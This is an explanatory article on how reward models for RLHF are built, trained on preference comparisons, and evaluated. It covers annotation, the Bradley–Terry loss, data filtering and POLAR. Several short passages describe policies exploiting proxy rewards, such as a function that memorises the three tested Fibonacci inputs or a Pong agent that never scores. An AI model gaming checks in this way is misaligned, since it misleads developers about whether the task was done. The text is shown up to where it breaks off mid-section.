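# Reward Models in RLHF and Direct Alignment: What They Are Trained to Do and Where They Are Used

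## What a reward model is and where it came from

A reward model is a language model adapted to grade text. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called the score (or, in many papers, the "reward"). A higher score is a prediction that people would prefer the response. Developers train the model on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, and a person or an AI judge has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Reward models are best known for their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI named as ChatGPT's training method when it announced the system in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process called post-training, which covers nearly everything developers do to a model after it has learned from web text.

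### Responses as probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.18. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes tiny, so researchers usually work with its logarithm (about −1.71 for 0.18), which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. To write a response, the model draws one token at a time from these probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different response on each run. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language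 model in training, and the action is usually the whole response.

All training moves probability from some texts to others. The stages differ in what decides the direction.

Pretraining raises the probability a model gives to the token that came next in a huge body of mostly web text. The resulting base model continues documents. The RLHF Book, the online version of Lambert's textbook, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an open, post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

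Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. The model is now trained on prompts paired with good responses, so it assigns more probability to text that has the form of a reply.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own responses rather than copying examples. Each response then receives a score, the reward, from a source outside the policy, and the algorithm makes the tokens of high-reward responses more probable and those of low-reward responses less probable. The reward applies to the response as a whole, and it includes information about what to avoid, which a set of good examples can't supply directly.

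### Two functions that recur

Reinforcement learning in RLHF starts from a model that already writes well, and careless training can ruin it. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference model, and charge the policy a penalty for moving away from it. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

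Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, "yes" and "no", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the policy hadn't changed. If the reference model had given "yes" a probability of only 0.01, the same trained policy would have a divergence of 3.82 nats, about ten times as much. The penalty is therefore mild when training shifts probability among responses the reference model might well have written, and heavy when it concentrates probability on responses the reference model would almost never write. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them in the first example gives 0.511 nats. The KL coefficient, β,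 sets the weight of the penalty, so a small β lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward.

The logistic function turns any number into a probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function converts a number into a probability, giving 0.5 at zero, 0.88 at 2 and 0.12 at −2. Reward models need it because they output scores but are trained on choices between responses. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, applies the function to the difference between two scores, so a response that scores 2 points higher than another should be preferred about 88% of the time.

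### Why the score has to be learned

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its examples, but how closely an output resembles them is only loosely related to its quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give several reasons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also rewards the model for assigning probability to every human example, including poor ones.

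Reinforcement learning could optimise quality directly if someone could write a formula for it, but nobody can do that for most of what people want from a language model. Summarisation had an automatic measure, ROUGE, which compares a summary with a human-written one, but researchers had long criticised it for matching human judgement poorly. The problem is older than language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted.

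Having people grade every output during training, instead of using a reward model, would take too much time. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the policy went through 1 million training episodes, each consisting of one summary and one grade. The researchers had collected about 65,000 human comparisons. Training runs have since grown much larger. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that Beam, a model released in October 2026, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. The contractors who compared one- or two-second video clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, 100 million judgements would take one person more than 80,000 hours, and reading a long response takes far longer than watching a clip.

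A reward model solves this problem. People make tens of thousands of judgements, a model learns to predict them, and its predictions then replace human judgements millions of times. The drawback is that training now optimises for a prediction of human judgement. OpenAI called its reward model "only a proxy for human preferences" because it was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries.

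### From video clips to ChatGPT

Researchers were learning rewards from human feedback before deep learning came to dominate the field. In TAMER, a system from the late 2000s, people scored an agent's actions as it acted, and the system fitted a reward model to those scores. Lambert counts it among the first approaches that look like modern RLHF, though Christiano and colleagues note that it handled much simpler tasks, which an agent could learn quickly.

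Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in its environment and learned from the predicted reward. The system sent pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour to a person, who said which clip was better, called them equal or declined to compare them. A neural network adjusted its reward predictions to fit all the comparisons so far. The team asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently, especially on the robotics tasks.

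On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned substantially on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. This result is more telling because the task had no true reward to compare against, and a backflip is easy to recognise but very hard to write a formula for. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

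In the same study, when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward predictor had no data on the behaviour that the policy developed later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training helped to prevent this.

OpenAI soon applied the method to language. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI trained a model with 774 million parameters to summarise text, using 60,000 human labels. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the text, because the labellers, whom OpenAI had asked only to ensure accuracy, preferred copied sentences. The training made the policy match the labellers' preferences, but these differed from what the researchers had intended.

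Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their labellers, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They built the reward model by adding an output layer that returns one number to a model already fine-tuned on summaries. They then trained the policy to increase that number using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Some of the gain came from length, since labellers liked longer summaries and the policies learned to write them. With length held constant, the preference for the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter policy fell from about 70% to 65%, so most of the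 improvement remained.

Summaries are a narrow task. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface, from brainstorming to rewriting to questions of fact. The resulting models were called InstructGPT, and the recipe has three steps:

1. Labellers write good responses to prompts, and the developers fine-tune GPT-3 on them (about 13,000 prompts).
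2. Labellers rank several responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model on the rankings (33,000 prompts).
3. The policy writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the expected score (31,000 prompts, with no human labels).

About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of these contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and do not claim that it captures human values more broadly. The labellers preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. ChatGPT followed later the same year, using the same methods with slightly different data collection.

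Since then, the score has come to be used beyond the third step, in four main ways. In reinforcement learning, developers train the policy to increase the score. In direct alignment, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the main example, they train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities, compared with the reference model's, then define an implicit score. When a finished model is in use, a system can sample several responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest score. Developers can also score candidate responses and keep only the highest-scoring ones as training data.

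### Learned scores and checked rewards in 2026

A program can check some responses without predicting anyone's opinion. Lambert's textbook gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a prompt asking for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the check is a set of unit tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Lambert contrasts both prompts with a request to explain opportunity cost, which a script can't grade because the grader has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness.

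Lambert and the rest of the Tülu 3 team named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made it central to training reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they reply. The training loop is much the same as in RLHF, except that the checking program replaces the reward model.

Checked rewards have a large practical advantage over learned scores because they are harder to exploit. Lambert notes that several developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty altogether, partly for this reason. But checked rewards can still be exploited. The textbook's Fibonacci example tests the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a function that stored those three results would earn full reward. A check is reliable only to the extent that it covers what the developer wanted, and some tasks have no check because nobody can write one.

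By 2026 reinforcement learning had become the largest use of computing at leading laboratories. Lambert's lecture cites SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of computing at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The estimates don't separate training that uses a reward model's scores from training that rewards outputs for passing a check. Much of the growth probably comes from the second kind, since Lambert describes current large runs as practice across roughly a million task environments, and the textbook treats the reward model as optional in such training.

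Learned scores are still used alongside rewards based on checking solutions. Lambert writes that reasoning models still rely on large amounts of RLHF, and the published recipe for DeepSeek R1 shows one way to combine the two. Its main reinforcement learning stage uses reasoning problems with checkable solutions. Its final stage mixes such problems with general prompts, for which reward models trained on preferences score the responses. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not made public how they combine the two kinds of reward.

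## How comparisons are turned into a score

### What an annotator sees and marks

The data used to train a reward model usually comes from human labellers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers first rate each response to a prompt separately, scoring its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about specific faults, such as whether it ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. The labellers then saw all the responses to that prompt together, between four and nine of them, and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. The team trained the reward model only on the rankings, which they split into pairs, dropping the ties. Four responses give up to six pairs, and nine give up to 36.

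Other teams show two responses and ask how much better one is than the other. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so annotators must pick one response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also required a choice in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote a justification. They could instead mark both responses as too bad to compare.

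The written instructions matter as much as the scale, because they determine which qualities annotators prioritise. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Their reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those the team used to judge the finished models.

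Some developers train on ratings alone, but comparisons are more common. Annotators can compare two responses without agreeing on what 3 out of 5 means, and comparisons capture differences that a short scale misses. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. However, comparisons don't measure absolute quality. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

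### How often annotators agree

People who compare the same responses often disagree. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, whose judgements the team didn't use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI's own researchers agreed about 73% of the time in earlier work on summaries, so careless contractors don't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement.

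Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate any reward model can be. If two independent labellers agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always predicted the majority view would match a single labeller's choices between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if all the disagreement comes from comparisons on which labellers are evenly split, and the higher one if every comparison has the same chance of a dissenting vote. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on, so most of what they learned carried over to other people from the same pool.

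Wang and colleagues filtered out disagreement between annotators. Most pairs had three to five judgements. The team kept the three closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of the pairs because even the closest three judgements were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero, which meant no clear winner. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

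Some of that rise is automatic, because removing outlying judgements raises agreement among the rest. Better evidence for the filtering is that it improved the reward model. Wang and colleagues measured this on RewardBench, a standard test that counts how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when they put the most disputed 10% of pairs back, and to 92.3% when they also used all the judgements instead of the closest three. The drawback is that the filtered training set has few examples of prompts on which people really differ.

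### Labels from AI judges and from rules

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, and notes that many new teams skip human data and use a language model to label responses. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* reproduces an influential prompt for this, with instructions to compare two responses, ignore their order and length, explain the judgement briefly, and end by choosing one response or declaring a tie. For UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, GPT-4 instead rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts on four qualities. Other researchers later turned these ratings into pairs by labelling the response with the highest average rating as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

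AI judges also have biases, sometimes larger than people's. Wang and colleagues found that their human annotators preferred the second response shown to them in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They cite 2023 measurements of position bias between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges. Those models are now old, but randomising the order of the responses is still an easy precaution.

Some pairs can be labeled without a judge. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Developers can also build pairs from instructions that a program can check. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with that condition and once without it, then records both poems as responses to the full prompt and marks the one that meets the condition as chosen.

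Lambert advises collecting labels, whether from humans or AI, on responses from the policy itself or a closely related model. This is because models write differently, and the reward model will have to score this policy's responses during training. The mix of human and AI labels used for the latest models isn't public.

### From choices to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model turns these records into a training target. It gives each response a positive number $p$, its strength, and assumes that the chance of someone choosing response $i$ over response $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

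$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A response with strength 3 would beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network's output can be negative, however, so Lambert follows the usual practice of writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

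$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Turning comparisons into a score assumes that one number per response can explain every choice. This rules out circular preferences and treats disagreement between people who want different things as noise.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the task into minimising a loss. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is:

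$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives one response a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.4, a difference of 0.8. It then predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response with probability 0.69 and the other with probability 0.31. If the annotator chose the higher-scoring response, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose the other, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17.

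| Case | Chosen score | Rejected score | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Size of gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and annotator agree | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Annotator chose the other response | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| First case with 5 added to both scores | 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a score changes, and it determines how strongly training corrects the model. For this loss, its size is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice. Training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's with equal force. The correction is more than twice as strong when the model has the order wrong as when it has it right (0.69 against 0.31), and it would be only 0.007 if the chosen response were already 5 points ahead. Training therefore concentrates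 on pairs that the model orders wrongly or scores almost equally. Mislabelled pairs tend to be among them, which helps explain why noisy labels do so much damage.

Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability, because the formula uses only their difference. It multiplies both strengths by $e^5$, about 148, and the factor cancels. The comparisons therefore don't determine which score counts as zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point afterwards by shifting all the scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero. Multiplying the scores, however, does change the probability. Doubling 1.2 and 0.4, for example, doubles the difference to 1.6 and raises the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83.

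### Adding a score to a language model

Getting a score out of a language model takes only a small change to its structure. At each token, the model computes a hidden state, a list of often thousands of numbers that represents the text up to that point. A normal language model ends with a layer that converts the hidden state into one number for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers become the next-token probabilities. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear layer that has a single output:

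$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h_T + b$$

Here $h_T$ is the hidden state at the last token, $w$ is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of $h_T$, and $b$ is a constant. The layer multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. It uses the last token, often a special end-of-text marker, because language models process text from left to right, so only the final hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and response.

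If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the new layer adds 4,097 parameters to a model that may have billions. Training usually adjusts the rest of the network too, so the model's representation of the text changes along with the weights that turn it into a score.

During training, the reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and only the loss compares the two scores. Once trained, it can score a single response on its own. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much compute as generating one token, while a judge that writes out a comparison can need to generate hundreds.

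A reward model's performance depends partly on the model it starts from. Wang and colleagues got better results from the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 70B than from its base version. A larger model isn't always the better choice. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion. Larger reward models could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but their training was less stable and they greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

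### Choices in training

In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update, and averaging their losses. Each prompt then had the same weight, however many responses it had. This also reduced computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

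Reward models overfit easily even with this fix, so most developers train them for only one epoch, or one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% had little effect, but additional epochs quickly made the model worse on held-out comparisons. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found the same with a much larger model and fewer than 7,000 training pairs. They trained their rating-based models for two epochs.

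The basic loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Llama 2's developers used the strength of preference by subtracting a margin $m$ from the difference in scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

If annotators rate the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin can be 3, and the loss becomes small only when the chosen response scores well over 3 points higher. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as they scaled up.

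Wang and colleagues identified a possible weakness in the margin method. If annotators called a response much better ($m = 3$) and the model scores it only 1 point higher than the other, the order is right, but the margin raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13. They proposed multiplying the basic loss by $m$ instead, which has the same effect as repeating strongly preferred pairs in the data. The loss is then 0.94. If the model scores the much better response 3 points lower, multiplying gives a loss of 9.15, compared with 6.00 for the margin method. Multiplying therefore puts relatively more weight on serious mistakes and less on correct rankings with too small a gap.

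Developers can also train on a whole ranking at once, as the makers of the early open model Starling did. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: people pick the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of each pick is that response's strength divided by the total strength of the responses still available, including itself. For three responses with scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.61 × 0.71 = 0.44, and the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.83. With two responses, the Plackett–Luce model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

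None of these variants has become standard. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several reward models derived from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The original reward model had a higher average score than every version with a modified loss, though they caution that this may not hold for other models.

### Ratings and preferences compared on the same data

Ratings allow a different kind of training, regression, in which the model learns to predict the rating itself. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, so each response can be a training example on its own. Until 2024, nobody could compare the two approaches fairly using public data, because datasets had either ratings or preferences, but not both. Wang and colleagues then released preferences for prompts and responses that already had ratings, and trained Llama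 3.1 70B both ways.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, basic Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin subtracted | 91.5 |
| Preferences, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then preferences with loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that it matters little whether annotators give ratings or preferences, as long as training uses everything they recorded. With the basic loss, the model trained on preferences scored 1.5 points lower than the one trained on ratings. When the loss took into account how strong each preference was, the gap was 0.3 points, which is probably too small to mean anything. The team chose learning rates and final checkpoints by their RewardBench results, and retraining the best model without 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark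 lowered its accuracy by 0.4 points, from 93.7% to 93.3%.

The gain from combining the two formats is also modest, but a further experiment supports it. When the second stage used preference pairs derived from the ratings instead of the annotators' direct preferences, accuracy was 92.9%, no better than regression alone. The direct preferences therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack, which fits the finding that annotators often preferred one of two equally rated responses.

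The written justifications were less useful. Models that learned to write a justification and then name the better response reached at most 88.1%, while models that learned only to name it reached 90.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging two responses together is harder than scoring each separately. They also note that the dataset was small and its comments were free-form, and that more structured comments might work better.

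### More data or better data

An early estimate of the value of more data comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fits the accuracy of reward models trained on comparisons of helpfulness with this formula, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^4}$$

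If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the model's size adds about half a point. The pattern was less regular on other data, including comparisons of summaries.

Later work at larger scale found that the benefit depends on what the test measures. *WorldPM* (2025) describes models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on 15 million preference pairs from public forums. The models became steadily better at spotting deceptive features in responses as data and model size grew. On questions with well-defined answers, only the larger models improved. Results on subjective preferences showed no clear trend. A plausible reason is that more examples can help a model recognise errors but don't resolve annotators' differences in taste.

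Liu and colleagues argue that the quality of the preference pairs had been the main obstacle for open reward models. They gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after a two-stage check.

In the first stage, people and AI judges produced about 1 million pairs over eight rounds. Annotators checked a small set of pairs by hand, using search engines for facts and having a language model run code. The team then trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. Where it did badly, they retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool, eight if the model gave the human choice a probability of 0.5 or less and three if the probability was 0.69. AI judges labelled these pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples in their prompts.

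The second stage needed no further human work. If the best reward model from the first stage ranked a pair the same way as its existing label, the team could keep the pair without relabelling it. AI judges decided the other cases. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, was used as another filter.

In tests on an earlier version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave a model no better than the one trained on the small starting set. With checked pairs, performance kept rising as the data grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the total, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Pairs that failed the check were also useful once the team swapped their chosen and rejected labels, which suggests that many of the original labels were reversed.

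Liu and colleagues also tried to measure the contributions of people and AI judges separately, using only the first round. Filtering by AI judges alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human filtering improved it by 2.3. Giving the AI judges similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points.

Human labels did better in these results, but a further test shows that much of the benefit came from giving annotators time and tools to check the facts. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good response to that prompt should contain, and 3.2 points when they had the notes plus search engines and other tools. Each group of labels covered a different subset of the data, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided human judgement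 could be zero. AI judges with similar tools might narrow the gap.

In this study, the base model mattered as well as data quality. Two of the finished reward models had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same 26 million pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The one built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while the one built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3.

### Pretraining the score itself

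Language models learn most of what they know from unlabelled text. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method meant to train reward models on a similar scale. POLAR trains a reward model to identify which responses came from the same model rather than which response is better, because the first can be determined without human judgement.

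The team collected text from 184 policies, counting different checkpoints of the same model separately. For each opening passage, one policy wrote two continuations and another policy wrote one. The reward model took the opening and two continuations as input and returned a score for how well the continuations matched. The team trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss to score a pair from the same policy higher than a pair from different policies. The data came to 3.6 trillion tokens, as much as some language models use for pretraining.

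Because matching authors isn't the same as judging quality, a second stage trained the model on 150,000 examples in which people had ranked three responses to a prompt. The best response served as a reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst when comparing each with that reference. To score a new response, POLAR therefore needs a good reference response to the same prompt, whereas a conventional reward model needs only the prompt and the new response. POLAR's score measures how closely the new response matches the reference by the standards the model learned from the rankings.

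Dou and colleagues report large gains in predicting human preferences. On science and technology prompts, their 7-billion-parameter model was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional reward model. The comparison is uneven because only their model was trained to use a reference. The team also tested the conventional models with the reference added to their prompts, and reported whichever result was better.

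In ablations, the team removed parts of the method one at a time. A version with references but no pretraining was still competitive at predicting preferences. The benefit of pretraining appeared when the team used the scores to train a policy, the 8-billion-parameter model InternLM3, and measured its average result on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model (7 billion parameters) used to train the policy | Average benchmark result |
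| --- | --- |
| None (the starting policy) | 56.5 |
| Conventional, trained on the same human rankings | 59.7 |
| With references, without pretraining | 60.8 |
| With references and pretraining (POLAR) | 63.2 |

Pretraining accounts for 2.4 points of the improvement and the reference responses for about 1. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference responses left its average at 56.4, so they don't explain the result alone.

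Performance also improved predictably with size. In experiments on models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, held-out loss was proportional to $N^{-0.0425}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about 9%. But this loss measures how well the model tells policies apart, so it is only indirect evidence of how well a larger model would judge quality.

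The approach takes a lot of computation. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 specialised processors 175 hours, or about 160,000 processor-hours, while each round of fine-tuning on human rankings took about 8 processor-hours. Someone also has to write the references or take them from a strong language model. Dou and colleagues report early signs that a reference from a different prompt with similar reasoning can work, which would reduce the work of supplying them.

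## What the score means and what it leaves out

Training fits the score to annotators' choices between responses. Treating the score as a measure of quality requires four assumptions: that people choose the better response, that one number is enough to order all the responses to a prompt, that annotators share a standard, and that the learned pattern holds for new text. These assumptions hold often enough to make reward models useful, but they fail in known ways, and most of the failures would remain no matter how much more data of the same kind was added.

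### What comparisons can identify

Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, comparisons leave the zero point open, and they leave it open separately for every prompt. If $c(x)$ is any function of the prompt alone, then the shifted score

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

has the same loss as $r$ and ranks the responses to every prompt in the same order. Suppose a reward model gives two poems scores of 3 and 2, and gives two Python functions, written for another prompt, scores of −4 and −6. Adding 10 to both functions' scores puts them above the poems, and no comparison in the training data counts against the change. The comparisons support the claim that people would choose the first poem over the second about 73% of the time. They don't show that the first poem suits its prompt better than the functions suit theirs.

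More generally, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), two items can be meaningfully compared only where similar training comparisons connect them. A dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code gives no basis for comparing a poem with code. Developers could collect comparisons between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this, and argues that such pairs tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more reliable. But annotators would then have the odd task of deciding whether a poem meets one request better than a function meets another.

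A reward model uses the same weights to score every prompt, so $c(x)$ may carry information even though the loss doesn't require it to. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* on 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all the responses and kept the 30% with the highest scores. With six open reward models, the kept responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt from each score, which changes $c(x)$ but preserves every ranking within a prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across the six models, and fell most for a model trained on pairwise preferences.

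A model's average score for a prompt carries some information, but much of its variation between prompts seems to reflect something other than quality. On a second dataset, people's average ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Training on ratings helps because regression penalises a model when its average score for a prompt is wrong.

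### Choices as evidence of quality

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that what people choose isn't the same as what they prefer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert applies this point to annotators, whose preferences shift during and after labelling and depend on how the interface frames the comparison. An annotator may also choose a fluent but false response because they don't have time to check it. The Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments suggest that checking matters a lot, since labels improved the reward model far more when annotators had search engines and other tools.

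Judging a response is much easier than writing one, and annotators seem to care about accuracy. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people's judgements of whether a response was correct agreed almost perfectly with their judgements of its overall quality. But these people could only judge whether a response seemed correct to them, and the agreement would be just as high if they believed a false claim. Annotators' choices are therefore good evidence of qualities a reader can see, such as clarity, and weaker evidence of accuracy on anything the reader would have to look up.

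### One number for every response

Lambert traces the case for a single number to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem. Under the theorem, a single utility function can represent someone's preferences if they satisfy a few axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

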